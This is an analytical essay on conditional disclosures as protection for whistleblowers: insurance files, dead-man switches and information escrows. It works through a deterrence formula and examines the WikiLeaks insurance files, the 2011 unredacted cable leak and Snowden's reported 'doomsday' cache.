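# Insurance Files, Dead-Man Switches and Escrow as Protection for Whistleblowers

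## What a conditional disclosure is and how it could deter retaliation

A conditional disclosure is an arrangement to keep material secret unless a stated event occurs. Some whistleblowers use one to protect themselves. An employee who holds damaging documents arranges for their release if anyone jails, ruins or kills her, and makes sure that the people who might do so know. WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, made the idea famous.

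Retaliation means harm done to a person for reporting, from dismissal and lawsuits to violence. Anonymity is the obvious defence, but it often fails. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the cases that a British whistleblowing charity had published and found that in most of them very few people, sometimes only one, had known the facts. When so few people know, an employer can easily work out who talked. The harm can also extend well beyond one workplace. Over 40 British construction firms each paid £3,000 a year for access to a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 people, including whistleblowers and workers who had raised safety concerns. People who cannot stay anonymous therefore have reason to look for another way to deter retaliation.

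The trigger is the event that causes release. An insurance file is an encrypted file that its owner distributes in advance, with the key to be published if someone harms the owner. The name goes back to a file that WikiLeaks posted in July 2010, described in History of Information's *Wikileaks Installs an "Insurance File"*.

A dead-man switch releases material when its owner stops sending a regular sign of life. The name comes from machinery that stops when the operator lets go. Johnson's *Dead Man's Switch* gives a software version in a few lines of code. A rented server runs a small program at a fixed interval, such as once a month, to check for a marker that the owner should have left since the last run. If the marker is there, the program deletes it and waits for the next run. If not, it publishes the decryption key. The program would publish the key even if the owner had only forgotten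 to leave the marker, so Johnson advises adding an automatic reminder a week ahead.

In an escrow, a trustee, which can be a person or an organization, holds the material or a key to it under agreed release conditions. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) defines an information escrow as a mechanism of "conditional, intermediated communication" and retells an example that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1971. A patient at a Denver addiction clinic could write a letter confessing to cocaine use, addressed to, for example, the board that licensed him as a physician. The clinic, acting as trustee, locked the letter in a safe, tested him at random, and would send the letter if he tested positive. Ayres and Unkovic observe that real escrows tend to leave the trustee little discretion. That works well when the trigger is a laboratory result, but less well when the trustee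 has to decide something like whether an employer dismissed someone because she reported wrongdoing.

### Encryption and hashing

Encryption uses a secret string, called a key, to turn a file into data that is unreadable without the key. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US government's standards institute, specifies keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits (0s or 1s). A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody will find a randomly chosen one by trying them all, though a key based on a short password someone made up may be guessable. The owner of a large secret file can therefore give encrypted copies to thousands of strangers and guard only the key, which fits on a slip of paper. But publishing the key makes every copy readable at once, and the owner cannot re-encrypt copies that other people already hold.

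A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that the widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and that changing a single bit of the file gives a radically different result. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, it is infeasible to work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or to find two different files with the same hash. A whistleblower can therefore deposit the hash of a memo today without showing the memo to anyone. If the memo surfaces in two years, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether even one character has changed. A hash published or deposited in this way is called a commitment. It does not show that the memo is true, and it cannot be used to recover the memo if every copy is lost.

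### Three aims that people confuse

People set up conditional disclosures for different reasons, and an arrangement that serves one of them can be useless for another.

The word "insurance" suggests that the aim is to deter retaliation. Deterrence works, if it works at all, by changing what an employer or government expects to happen, so the potential retaliator has to know that the arrangement exists and find it credible.

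Johnson distinguishes self-defence from "defence of the leak", which means keeping evidence from being destroyed. An opponent might seize or wipe raw documents during the weeks a publisher spends sorting them, and a prearranged release makes the seizure pointless. Surviving copies are enough for this purpose, and they can be kept privately without threatening anyone.

A conditional disclosure can also provide corroboration, in which a report gains weight because others independently report the same thing. Ayres and Unkovic start from the problem that a lone accuser faces the whole counter-attack without knowing whether other victims exist, and so stays silent. People who come forward after a public complaint, meanwhile, invite suspicion that they copied it. If a trustee holds each report sealed until a matching one arrives, nobody has to go first in public, and each report counts for more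 because its author did not know of the others. Retaliation may become less likely because there are several people to retaliate against, but the scheme involves no threat.

A whistleblower who confuses these aims can choose the wrong method. If she mainly fears that her employer will delete the records, she needs a safe second copy, or perhaps only a way to prove later what the records contained. If she instead spreads an encrypted archive across the internet, she takes on all the risks of making a threat when she didn't need to make one.

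### When the threat deters

Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, writes about states and armies, but his central point also applies to conditional disclosures. The deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance that the threatener carries it out after a provocation minus the chance that he carries it out without one, so a punishment that will come either way does not deter.

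For a whistleblower this fits in one line. Let B be what the retaliator gains by retaliating, and L its loss if the material comes out. Let p1 be the chance of release if it retaliates, and p0 the chance of release if it does not. Retaliation then brings B − p1 × L on average, and leaving the whistleblower alone brings −p0 × L, because the material may come out even so. Holding back is the better choice only if

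B < (p1 − p0) × L.

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain 2 million by retaliating against an employee and lose 20 million if her documents came out. It puts the chance of release at 0.5 if it retaliates and 0.1 if it does not. Retaliating would therefore add (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 million = 8 million to its expected loss, more than the 2 million gain, so the company leaves her alone. If careless storage raised the chance of release without retaliation to 0.45, retaliating would add only (0.5 − 0.45) × 20 million = 1 million, so the company would come out ahead by retaliating, even though the documents were just as damaging and the employee just as determined. With the other figures unchanged, the threat deters retaliation only if the chance of release without retaliation (p0) is below 0.4.

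The formula assumes that the retaliator calculates, knows the odds it faces and cares only about the average outcome. Most employers and some governments don't fit that description, but the formula is still a good guide to where such schemes fail.

A suspected bluff lowers p1. Johnson points out that an owner may claim to have a switch but never build one, or build one that does not work, and that an opponent may find a way to disarm it. If the company in the example comes to think that the chance of release after retaliation is only 0.15, the threat is again worth 1 million. Slow retaliation also lowers p1. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, describes how opponents wear down a commitment by steps too small to provoke the promised response, as when a child told to stay out of the water wets his feet and then begins to wade. An employer can move a whistleblower to a worse post, then mark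 down her appraisals, then restructure her job out of existence, and it is unclear which step should trigger release. None of them would set off a dead-man switch, because the employee would keep sending her sign of life. Such a switch suits threats of death or detention, which most workplace retaliation does not involve.

Anything that could release the material by accident raises p0, such as a leaked password, a trustee who talks or a missed check-in. Third parties raise it too, because a switch that publishes on its owner's death gives everyone who wants the documents a motive to kill the owner. If someone does so, the government or company that the switch is meant to deter faces a release it did nothing to cause. Schneier (2013), in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, said of Snowden's reported arrangement that he would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than about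 being killed to keep them secret.

A threat to leak deters less if the owner wants to leak anyway. Johnson describes a game in which violence gives the attacker 1 point and takes 2 from the owner, while leaking gives the owner 1 point and takes 2 from the attacker, and concludes that two rational players will both do nothing. That doesn't follow, because the owner gains a point by leaking whether or not he has been attacked. An attacker who thinks ahead expects the leak in either case and might as well strike. In the terms used above, p1 and p0 are both 1 and the threat is worth nothing. Both players hold back only if something makes the leak depend on the attack. Schelling makes this point when he says that "One more step and I shoot" deters only together with "And if you stop I won't."

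This is awkward for whistleblowers, because most of them want the material out. A whistleblower who is going to publish everything has no threat left, but if she holds part of it back for her own safety, she may be keeping from the public something it needs to know. Her promise not to publish also becomes harder to believe once she asks for more than to be left alone. Schelling distinguishes between threats meant to prevent an action and threats meant to compel one, and notes that ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving the assurances that the second kind requires. The other side can go on leaving her alone indefinitely, but if she demands money or a change of policy, it has reason to wonder what she will demand next, since she cannot prove that she has deleted her last copy.

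L is less certain than it looks. The retaliator may not know what the file contains, and Johnson says that it then cannot judge how much the threat is worth. Myerson recommends making the size of the punishment as clear as possible. The material also becomes outdated, and the loss depends on how the public reacts. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues model whistleblowing as a game in which the public may side with the accused, side with the reporter or not care, and a regulator may or may not protect the source. They find that what happens to the whistleblower often depends on other people's motives and abilities. Suppose that the 20 million loss in the example occurs only if the public takes up the story, which has a one in five chance of happening. The expected loss falls to 4 million, the threat at p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.1 is worth 1.6 million, and the company retaliates. The loss may also fall on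 someone other than the retaliator. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that low-level staff pick on whistleblowers when they sense that management tacitly approves, and a supervisor with a grudge may lose nothing personally when the company's secrets come out.

If the content is dangerous in itself, the public also bears the risk p0, even when the deterrent works and nobody retaliates. A change that protects the whistleblower can then put everyone else at greater risk. Suppose one trustee holds the file, with a 0.5 chance of releasing it after retaliation and a 0.1 chance of letting it out otherwise, as in the first example. If five such trustees hold copies and act independently, the chance that at least one releases the file rises to about 0.97 after retaliation and about 0.41 without it. The value of the threat rises from 8 million to about 11 million, which makes the whistleblower safer,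 but the public's risk roughly quadruples.

### Material that nobody can call back

This problem is acute for two kinds of content that AI developers hold, model weights and hazardous findings. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model. A hazardous finding is a result whose details would help someone cause serious harm, such as a working method from a weapons-related test.

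Neither model weights nor a hazardous finding can be recalled after release. Weights are a file, and files copy perfectly. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that when a developer deliberately publishes weights, copies spread quickly and removing the built-in safeguards takes little skill or money. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. A developer can cut off a misuser's access to its own service, but not to a copy on someone else's machine. A hazardous finding may be no longer than a page, and a reader who has understood it can write it out again from memory, so deleting every copy would achieve little even if someone could find them all.

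An uncontrolled copy is one outside the developer's security that nobody can reliably recall or delete. Every insurance file is uncontrolled by design, since it protects its owner only if the opponent cannot collect all the copies. Encryption delays any harm from the contents for as long as the key stays secret and nobody breaks the encryption. NIST has committed to re-evaluating its encryption standard every five years and revising it if someone finds a weakness. A revised standard would protect new files, but copies already distributed would keep the old encryption.

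## WikiLeaks's insurance files, 2010 to 2016

WikiLeaks, a website founded by the Australian Julian Assange, publishes leaked documents. In July 2010 it released about 77,000 US military reports from the war in Afghanistan. On 30 July, according to Australian Book Review, it uploaded a file named insurance.aes256, and copies also went out by post on dozens of USB sticks. The file was 1.4 gigabytes, about 20 times the size of the Afghan reports, and nobody outside WikiLeaks could open it.

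WikiLeaks had reason to feel threatened that week, because the US defense secretary had condemned the Afghan release, the Justice Department was reportedly considering charges under the Espionage Act, and officials at Newark airport had questioned a WikiLeaks volunteer for three hours and taken his phones. But WikiLeaks never said that the file was a threat. It told the Associated Press (2010) that it did not discuss security procedures. Assange also declined to comment when asked about the file in Democracy Now!'s *Julian Assange Responds to Increasing US Government Attacks on WikiLeaks* (2010), though he added that it "might be worth ensuring that important parts of history do not disappear". Taken literally, his remark describes a backup, which Johnson would call defence of the leak. Satter (2010) reported in *WikiLeaks posts huge encrypted file to Web* that the idea that WikiLeaks would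 publish the key if someone detained its staff came from contributors to technology sites.

Assange became more explicit in early December 2010, in an online Q&A with *Guardian* readers. Truthdig's *Julian Assange Has a Backup Plan* reprints his answer that more than 100,000 people had the archive of US diplomatic cables in encrypted form, along with other material, and that "If something happens to us, the key parts will be released automatically." The correspondent who had asked about his plans published the same words in domain-b's *Encrypted material spread out to 100,000 people, says Assange* (2010). The promise is vague, because "something" could mean an arrest, a killing or the loss of the website, and "the key parts" could mean the most important documents or the parts of a decryption key.

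### Why copying comes before the key

A large file takes time to spread. If WikiLeaks had kept its archive on one server and begun to publish only after an attack, the attacker could have cut off the server before many people had finished downloading. People download an insurance file in advance. While the key is secret, the archive attracts less attention because nobody can read it, and copies accumulate on machines whose owners the opponent cannot identify. Much of the copying ran over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central server to shut down because each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others.

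After that, the only thing left to publish is the key. A 256-bit key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, short enough for a single tweet. To stop the release, a government would have to suppress the key everywhere or find and destroy every copy of the file. If it destroyed 99.9% of 100,000 copies, 100 would remain, and any one of them would be enough for the release.

### Schneier's test for a bluff

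Outsiders could not tell whether the file contained anything. Two cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Paul Kocher, told the Associated Press that the encryption was practically unbreakable and that the contents were anyone's guess. Kocher asked whether it was a bluff. Schneier (2010), in *WikiLeaks Insurance File*, pointed out that 1.4 gigabytes of random data would look exactly the same, and described how WikiLeaks could have proved otherwise:

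1. Encrypt each document under its own key.
2. Ask someone to choose a document at random, in public.
3. Publish the key to that document only.

The owner has to distribute the encrypted documents before the choice, or she could swap in a real one afterwards. The chooser also has to be independent, because an accomplice would pick a document he knew to be real. If the owner has distributed only random data, she will not find a key that turns the chosen item into a readable document, so a complete bluff fails at the first opening.

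A partial bluff can go undetected for longer. If half of the items are genuine and the rest are filler, the chance that five items opened at random are all genuine is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%. Finding five genuine items out of five is therefore strong evidence that more than half of the archive is real, but much weaker evidence that nearly all of it is. If 90% of the items are genuine, five random openings will all find genuine items 59% of the time, and it takes 29 openings to bring that chance below 5%.

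A separate key for each document would also have let the owner answer a small provocation by releasing a few documents. With a single key she could only release everything or nothing. She would not have to guard 250,000 keys, because she could compute each one by hashing a master secret together with the document's number. Publishing one of these keys would not reveal the master secret.

The test is a poor measure of how much damage the archive could do. If one document in a thousand would bring down a minister and the others are routine, five random openings will find it about 0.5% of the time. An opening also does not prove that a document is authentic, since a forger can encrypt forgeries. That matters less for deterrence, because the government concerned can compare the document with its own records. The test also does not measure whether anyone will publish the remaining keys when the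 trigger occurs (p1 in the formula above), so a genuine archive will always pass, even if its owner would never release it.

Readers discussing later files in Slashdot's *Wikileaks Releases A Massive "Insurance" File That No One Can Open* (2013) suggested a simpler proof, sending the key privately to the government in question. The government already has the documents, so it would learn only that WikiLeaks has them too. Another reader objected that it would then know exactly what to expect and could limit the damage in advance. Both points are right, so sending the key makes L clearer but may also reduce it.

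### How the unredacted cables came out in 2011

In November 2010 WikiLeaks and five news organizations began publishing selections from about 250,000 US State Department cables, after removing the names of informants who could be in danger. Less than a year later the complete set, including the names, was on the internet, although no trigger had occurred and nobody had decided to carry out a threat.

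*Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011), a reconstruction for *Der Spiegel*, one of the five partners, is the fullest contemporary account. Assange had put an encrypted file of all the cables on a WikiLeaks server for David Leigh, a *Guardian* journalist. He wrote the passphrase on a slip of paper but left out one word, which Leigh had to remember. The file stayed on the server in a hidden subfolder. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, WikiLeaks's German spokesman, took a copy of the server's data when he left, apparently without knowing what was in the subfolder. After the first cables appeared, attackers tried to knock the site offline, and Amazon, PayPal and Mastercard withdrew their services. Supporters responded by sharing a bundle of everything WikiLeaks had published, which also contained the hidden file. *WikiLeaks publishes all 251,000 US embassy cables* dates the upload to the day of Assange's arrest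 in December 2010.

In February 2011 the *Guardian* published its book about WikiLeaks, in which Leigh described the meeting and printed the passphrase, including the missing word. Anyone who bought the book now had the passphrase, and thousands of people had the file without knowing it. By then Assange and Domscheit-Berg were feuding in public, and Domscheit-Berg had founded a rival site, OpenLeaks. In August people around OpenLeaks began to talk about the hidden file to show that Assange could not be trusted with secrets, and someone told a journalist at the German weekly *Der Freitag* where to find the passphrase. The paper withheld the details but published enough for others to start looking. The Register (2011) reported on 30 August that *Der Freitag* had the 1.73-gigabyte file and the means to open it.

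Assange had already telephoned the State Department on 26 August, according to the transcript in Assange Defense's *Assange's Call to the State Department*. He warned a department lawyer that the whole archive would probably become public within days, and asked that officials warn anyone at risk. The lawyer asked whether WikiLeaks could change the key or move the file. Assange said it could not, because other people held the copies, at perhaps five locations, and did not know what they had. He thought it might be possible to slow the release but not to stop it. WikiLeaks had just published some 100,000 unclassified cables in the hope of reducing demand for the rest.

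Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist, described the order of events when he testified for the defence at Assange's extradition hearing in 2020. A searchable copy of the cables appeared on 31 August, followed by torrents. The US government obtained the cables from one of the torrents on 1 September, and WikiLeaks published the full set on 2 September. Murray (2020), who supports Assange, recorded this testimony in *Your Man in the Public Gallery*. Press Gazette's *Wikileaks not primary publisher of unredacted cables as they appeared elsewhere first* reports that counsel for the US government suggested that Grothoff was biased. However, Stöcker, who wrote at the time and had no sympathy for WikiLeaks, also reported that the cables were public by the evening of 31 August.

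WikiLeaks accused Leigh of breaking a confidentiality agreement and an unnamed person in Germany of passing the passphrase on. Assange had named Domscheit-Berg in the telephone call. *WikiLeaks accuses Guardian over unredacted cables leak* reported a *Guardian* spokesperson's reply that the paper had understood the password to be temporary, that the book did not give the file's location, and that WikiLeaks had had seven months to remove the files. The Independent's *Uncensored WikiLeaks cables posted online* reported that Leigh told the Associated Press that what he had printed was "obsolete and harmless".

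The *Guardian*'s defence treats the passphrase for an encrypted file like the password for a website account, which can expire because the website can stop accepting it. A file's passphrase works on every copy for as long as a copy exists. If the upload dates from December 2010, removing the file from the server in February would have achieved nothing. That date is not quite settled, because Assange told the State Department that the copies had not been there the year before. WikiLeaks was also at fault, because it had left the file where its own supporters would copy it. It may have used the same passphrase for two files as well. iMediaEthics' *WikiLeaks Accuses Guardian of Breaking Agreement* quotes James Ball, a *Guardian* reporter who had worked for WikiLeaks, as saying that the leaked file was a different one from the file the paper had used, with the same passphrase. The harm depended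 on both Leigh's mistake and WikiLeaks's.

Some readers took the leaked archive for the insurance file, and people still repeated this in 2013. Schneier (2011), in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, at first thought it possible that WikiLeaks had used one key for both, then added WikiLeaks's statement that the keys were different. A commenter on his blog tried the printed passphrase on insurance.aes256 and failed to open it. Although the insurance file stayed shut, the release is a fair warning about such files, since it arose from the same combination of an encrypted archive in many hands and a short secret that more than one person knew. It also weakened WikiLeaks's threat, because Assange had said that the cables were in the material he had spread, and nobody could threaten to publish them after September 2011.

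### The later files and the hashes of October 2016

WikiLeaks went on to post larger insurance files. In August 2013, while it was helping Edward Snowden, it released three at once, of about 3.6, 49 and 349 gigabytes, and asked supporters to copy them. Larger files are harder to copy widely. At 20 megabits a second, the 2010 file takes less than ten minutes to download and the largest 2013 file takes almost 39 hours. One Slashdot reader showed that his disk was too small to hold the largest file. On 17 June 2016, WikiLeaks released an 88-gigabyte file with the message "Protect our coming publications".

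That message again suggests a backup. International Business Times UK's *WikiLeaks unleashes new 88GB 'insurance file' onto the web* reports that Assange told Google's Eric Schmidt in 2011 that WikiLeaks distributed encrypted copies of sensitive material it planned to publish in the coming year. He said, "Ideally, we will never reveal the key", because some of the material still needed redaction. On this account, WikiLeaks would release the key if it could no longer publish normally. The same file could also serve as a threat, and WikiLeaks did not need to say whether it was meant as a backup or a threat.

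On 16 October 2016 WikiLeaks tweeted several long strings of characters labelled as a "pre-commitment". Many people concluded that Assange was dead and that a dead-man switch had begun to publish the keys to the insurance files. Snopes' *WikiLeaks' Julian Assange Isn't Dead, Just Offline* (2016) traced the rumour and explained that the strings were hashes of material WikiLeaks had yet to release, published so that readers could later check that nobody had altered it.

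The mistake was easy to make because a 256-bit key and a 256-bit hash both take 64 characters and look the same, though a hash cannot decrypt a file. The rumour became more believable when WikiLeaks announced shortly afterwards that someone had cut Assange's internet connection at the Ecuadorian embassy in London, where he had lived since 2012. It then named Ecuador's government as responsible. Thousands of people briefly believed that the trigger had occurred. An opponent could have believed it too, and the threat of release no longer restrains an opponent who thinks the release has already begun.

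### Whether the files deterred anyone

Assange's promise of December 2010 was first tested within days, when British police arrested him on a warrant from Sweden, which wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences. WikiLeaks released no key. Assange himself gave good evidence of this in the call of August 2011, when he was under house arrest in Norfolk. He distinguished the leaked archive from the insurance files, and said that some 100,000 people had copies of the insurance files but only WikiLeaks had the keys.

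No key came out when Ecuador cut Assange's internet connection in 2016 either. British police removed him from the embassy in April 2019, and he spent 62 months in custody while fighting extradition to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Sentenced*. Nobody seems to have published a key during those years. The evidence for this is the absence of any report, which is weaker than Assange's own statement about 2010, but a working key to files that so many people held would have been hard to miss.

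The files did not prevent Assange's arrest, prosecution or long imprisonment. In 2010 a former White House speechwriter suggested in the *Washington Post* that the US could use intelligence and military assets against him. Nobody killed or abducted him, and the files may have been one reason. But a government has many other reasons not to kill a publisher in London, and nothing in the public record shows that an official considered the files.

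There are several possible explanations for why no release followed Assange's arrests in 2010 and 2019. The trigger may have been his death, not his arrest. The files may have been backups all along, with the talk of automatic release added for effect. Whoever held the keys may have decided that a release would endanger informants and ruin Assange's defence in court. Or some of the files may have been bluffs. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, but all of them have the same effect on an opponent. After December 2010, anyone planning to arrest Assange could reasonably put the chance of a release close to zero, so the threat, which had little force in 2010, had even less by 2019.

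The threat was also aimed at the wrong people. Sweden requested the first arrest and Britain carried it out, but much of the harm from a release would have fallen on the United States and the people named in its cables.

In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy under the Espionage Act and went home to Australia. The plea agreement required him to do everything in his power to have unpublished US material returned or destroyed, including material held by WikiLeaks and its affiliates, Lauria reported for *Consortium News*. If he instructed WikiLeaks's editors to destroy it, he had to give the US government a sworn statement that he had given the instruction, according to SCC Online's *Inside the Plea Agreement signed between US Government and Wikileaks founder*. *The Damaging Precedent of the Julian Assange Espionage Guilty Plea* (emptywheel, 2024) counts the clause as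 one of three concessions he made.

No such clause can remove the copies of the insurance files on strangers' disks. The files would stay unreadable if every copy of the keys were destroyed, but neither Assange nor the US government can prove that nobody kept one.

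## What Snowden and Ellsberg did with their copies

Edward Snowden copied a large number of secret documents while he worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In June 2013 he gave many of them to journalists in Hong Kong, and by the end of the month the US government had charged him with espionage. WikiLeaks could keep publishing while Assange was under arrest, but Snowden was one person, and jailing or killing him might have ended the story. On 17 June he told *Guardian* readers in a live chat that the government could not "cover this up by jailing or murdering me". Taken by itself, the remark means that the documents would be published whatever happened to him, which gives nobody a reason to leave him alone.

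### Greenwald's account

The claim that Snowden had also set up a conditional release comes mainly from Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received the documents. In late June, Lake reported in *Greenwald*, a Daily Beast article, that Greenwald had told him many people around the world held encrypted copies of the archives without the passwords, and would get access if "anything happens at all to Edward Snowden". This was an insurance file with chosen holders, whereas WikiLeaks had let anyone download its files.

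Greenwald had thousands of documents and believed that Snowden had more, because Snowden did not want to give journalists anything he thought they should not publish. Examples were technical blueprints of the NSA's eavesdropping network, which other states could use to monitor their own citizens, and documents that would expose undercover staff. If the archives contained such material, the threat was partly to release documents that Snowden himself wanted to keep secret. That would have made the potential loss to the government (L) very large, but it would also have given the government a reason to doubt that he would release them.

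The trigger became narrower in July, when Greenwald said, in a statement that Schneier quoted, that the arrangement was "more nuanced" than a release on Snowden's death. Its purpose was to protect Snowden against "extremely rogue behavior" by the United States, which Greenwald explained as violence intended to end his life. Techdirt, in *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target*, pointed out that nobody had said whether arrest or extradition would also count. Those were the most likely forms of retaliation, and a government that wanted to put Snowden on trial could read the July version as permission to arrest or extradite him.

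In a column that Common Dreams (2013) reprinted, Greenwald objected to press reports that he and Snowden were blackmailing the US government. He had told the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that the government should be praying for Snowden's safety. In the column, he said that he had been stating a fact, not making a threat, and that he had no access to the "insurance" documents and no role in any switch. Whether it was a fact or a threat hardly matters for deterrence, since a government that believes the fact will react as it would to a threat. Greenwald's lack of access matters more, because it means that he was repeating what Snowden had told him and could not check it.

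An incident in Hong Kong shows why the exact trigger mattered. Vanity Fair reports that an intermediary from the local government told Snowden he might have to wait in jail while a judge considered extradition. His lawyers said he was especially bothered that he would have no computer there. A dead-man switch that relied on his own regular check-ins would have been triggered by his detention as well as by his murder. To avoid that, he would have needed a very long interval between check-ins, or a trustee who could tell an arrest from a death.

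### The "doomsday" cache

Reuters' *Spies worry over 'doomsday' cache stashed by ex-NSA contractor Snowden* (2013) added details that November, all from unnamed sources. Seven current and former US officials, along with other sources, described a heavily encrypted collection on a data cloud that was separate from what Snowden had given the press and included the names of US and allied intelligence personnel. Two of the sources said that opening it took several passwords, that at least three people held them, and that each worked for only a short time every day. One source called the cache an "insurance policy" against arrest or physical harm. Greenwald told Reuters that he stood by what he had said about Snowden's precautions and had nothing to add.

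The details made several security experts sceptical, according to Slashdot's *Intelligence Officials Fear Snowden's 'Doomsday' Cache*. The owner of a file can require several passwords by encrypting it several times over, or by using secret sharing, which splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer learn nothing. The daily time window is harder to explain, because the passphrase of an encrypted file does not expire, as the leak of the diplomatic cables had shown. A time limit works only if a server checks the time before it releases the file or part of the key. Anyone who seized or hacked that server could bypass the limit, and the NSA was better placed than almost anyone to do so. The sources may have garbled a real arrangement, or they may have been guessing.

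Kevin Gosztola, a journalist quoted in Common Dreams' *Is 'Doomsday Cache' Story Latest Effort to Smear Snowden?*, called the story "spoon-fed" propaganda. Officials who wanted Snowden to look dangerous did have a reason to describe a hidden list of agents' names. But Greenwald, who had no wish to help them, had already said that other people held encrypted archives. It is therefore fairly well supported that such copies existed in 2013, but the claims about the passwords, the cloud and the names come only from the officials.

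Belief in a cache could have deterred the government even if no cache existed. Reason's *Does Edward Snowden Have a "Doomsday" Cache of Super-Secret Documents?* argued that officials probably had to assume there was one, because it was the obvious precaution for a man in his position. StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, a pseudonymous post to a cryptography mailing list, made a similar point about instructions left with a lawyer, which the NSA could neither verify nor safely dismiss. The formula from the first section supports this when a release would harm the government far more than killing Snowden would benefit it. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the threat would work if killing him raised the chance of release by more than 1 percentage point.

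Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's investigation, told *Vanity Fair* that the agency still did not know exactly what Snowden had taken. Officials spoke of 1.7 million files. Snowden called this a "scare number" that counted everything he had dealt with electronically in his career.

### What Snowden said himself

Snowden made his clearest statement in the same *Vanity Fair* article, which Common Dreams (2014) previewed in April. Asked about the doomsday cache, he replied, "Who would set up a system that incentivizes others to kill them?" He said of his own holdings, "I know exactly how many documents I have. Zero." He said he had carried no documents to Russia because he did not want to risk it.

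Snowden's answer about the cache is hard to reconcile with what Greenwald said he had been told. Greenwald may have misunderstood or overstated a backup plan. Snowden may have had a switch in June 2013 and dismantled it once he was settled in Russia, or he may have avoided a direct answer by replying with a rhetorical question. Other people could also have held encrypted copies even if he had no documents himself. The backup explanation best fits Greenwald's first account, in which the archives were meant to ensure that the stories came out. It doesn't explain why the passwords were to follow if Snowden came to harm, unless those too were meant only to let other people finish publishing.

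Snopes notes that in August 2016 Snowden tweeted a code that looked like a hash and quickly deleted it. The episode is still unexplained.

### Killing the owner to force a release

In his question, Snowden repeated Schneier's July 2013 objection that people who want the documents released have a reason to kill the owner. Schneier advised anyone designing such a system to consider all adversaries, including those the owner has no quarrel with.

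Suppose that, without a switch, the chance that the government kills the owner in a given year is 2% and the chance that someone else does is 0.5%, or about 2.5% in total. If the switch cuts the risk from the government to 0.5%, the owner is safer only if the risk from everyone else stays below 2%. A switch is a bad choice for someone whose government was unlikely to kill him anyway, because it can reduce that risk only slightly and adds to the risk from others.

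Readers of Schneier's blog replied within minutes that the switch also gave the US government a reason to protect Snowden from everybody else. Techdirt agreed, and added that the public would blame the United States no matter who killed him. The argument is good but has two weaknesses. Snowden was in Moscow, where US officials could do little to guard him. And another reader observed that the most reliable way to protect him was to capture him, so wanting him alive gave the government a reason to take him into custody.

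Other replies questioned whether such killers existed. A killer would have to know roughly what was in the files, or the release might damage the killer too. Foreign intelligence services would rather read the documents privately than have them published, and a service able to kill Snowden could probably force him to hand them over. Techdirt concluded that the danger came mainly from individuals who were hostile to the United States or wanted chaos. Coercion is also a danger, and an owner can reduce it only by being unable to produce the documents or the key, which is one advantage of holding "zero".

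The objection that a switch gives anyone who wants the files released a reason to kill their owner was sound in Snowden's case, but probably not decisive. It is much more serious when strangers want the contents for their own use and do not mind everyone else getting them too. An owner could reduce this risk by telling only the government about the switch, since deterrence does not need a public announcement, but Greenwald described Snowden's arrangement to a news website. An owner could also limit the trigger to a killing by the government, but no automatic program can determine who killed someone. A trustee would have to decide who was responsible, perhaps over months and with poor evidence, and a killer who wanted the release would try to make the government look guilty.

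*Reason* thought the cache was probably why nobody killed Snowden, but Russia's protection is at least as good an explanation. Reuters reported that, because he was in Moscow, US and British authorities were concentrating more on the consequences of the leaks than on catching him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden denies that he's a Russian spy* reports that his lawyer asked for better security in early 2014, after a news report in which unnamed US intelligence officials said they wanted him dead and discussed ways to do it. Those officials do not sound deterred. The government also revoked his passport and, by Greenwald's account, pressed its allies to close their airspace to planes that might be carrying him, but no release followed.

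### Copies in several newsrooms

Snowden had a simpler protection that certainly existed. He gave documents to several journalists in different countries, so that stopping him or any one of them would not stop the stories. There was no trigger, and he did not have to keep showing that he was alive. Release did not depend on retaliation, so the arrangement was not a threat. It lowered B, the retaliator's gain, because silencing him would no longer keep anything secret. B did not fall to zero, however. One of Schneier's readers argued that the government's real aim was to punish leakers as a warning to others, and a prison sentence serves that aim however many newsrooms have the files.

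The British government tested the arrangement in the summer of 2013. The *Guardian* had about 50,000 documents in London, while Greenwald was in Brazil and Laura Poitras, the film-maker who worked with him, was in Berlin. *Vanity Fair* reports that a senior official threatened the paper with legal action in June. The *Guardian*'s editor, Alan Rusbridger, answered that the documents were already all over the world. He sent a copy to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom in New York, and asked the *New York Times* to store another. The *Times* accepted 14 conditions, including a secure room and a rule that only *Guardian* reporters could see the raw documents. In July the *Guardian*'s editors destroyed the drives in London while two men from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, watched, but reporting from the archive continued.

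By then Snowden had lost control over who held his documents. He was furious that the *New York Times* had a copy, because he had avoided the paper after it delayed an earlier story about NSA wiretapping for almost a year. Later he said that journalists should make the final decisions about the public interest. The Intercept (2017), which Greenwald co-founded, insisted that Snowden had not made the decision to publish any of the documents that appeared. The editors were therefore trustees with full discretion, which a dead-man switch lacks. Reuters's sources said the unpublished material contained names and résumés of GCHQ staff, and Reuters found that no outlet had published any names of British intelligence personnel. The WikiLeaks cables had come out with informants' names in them, so this is a substantial point in favour of discretion.

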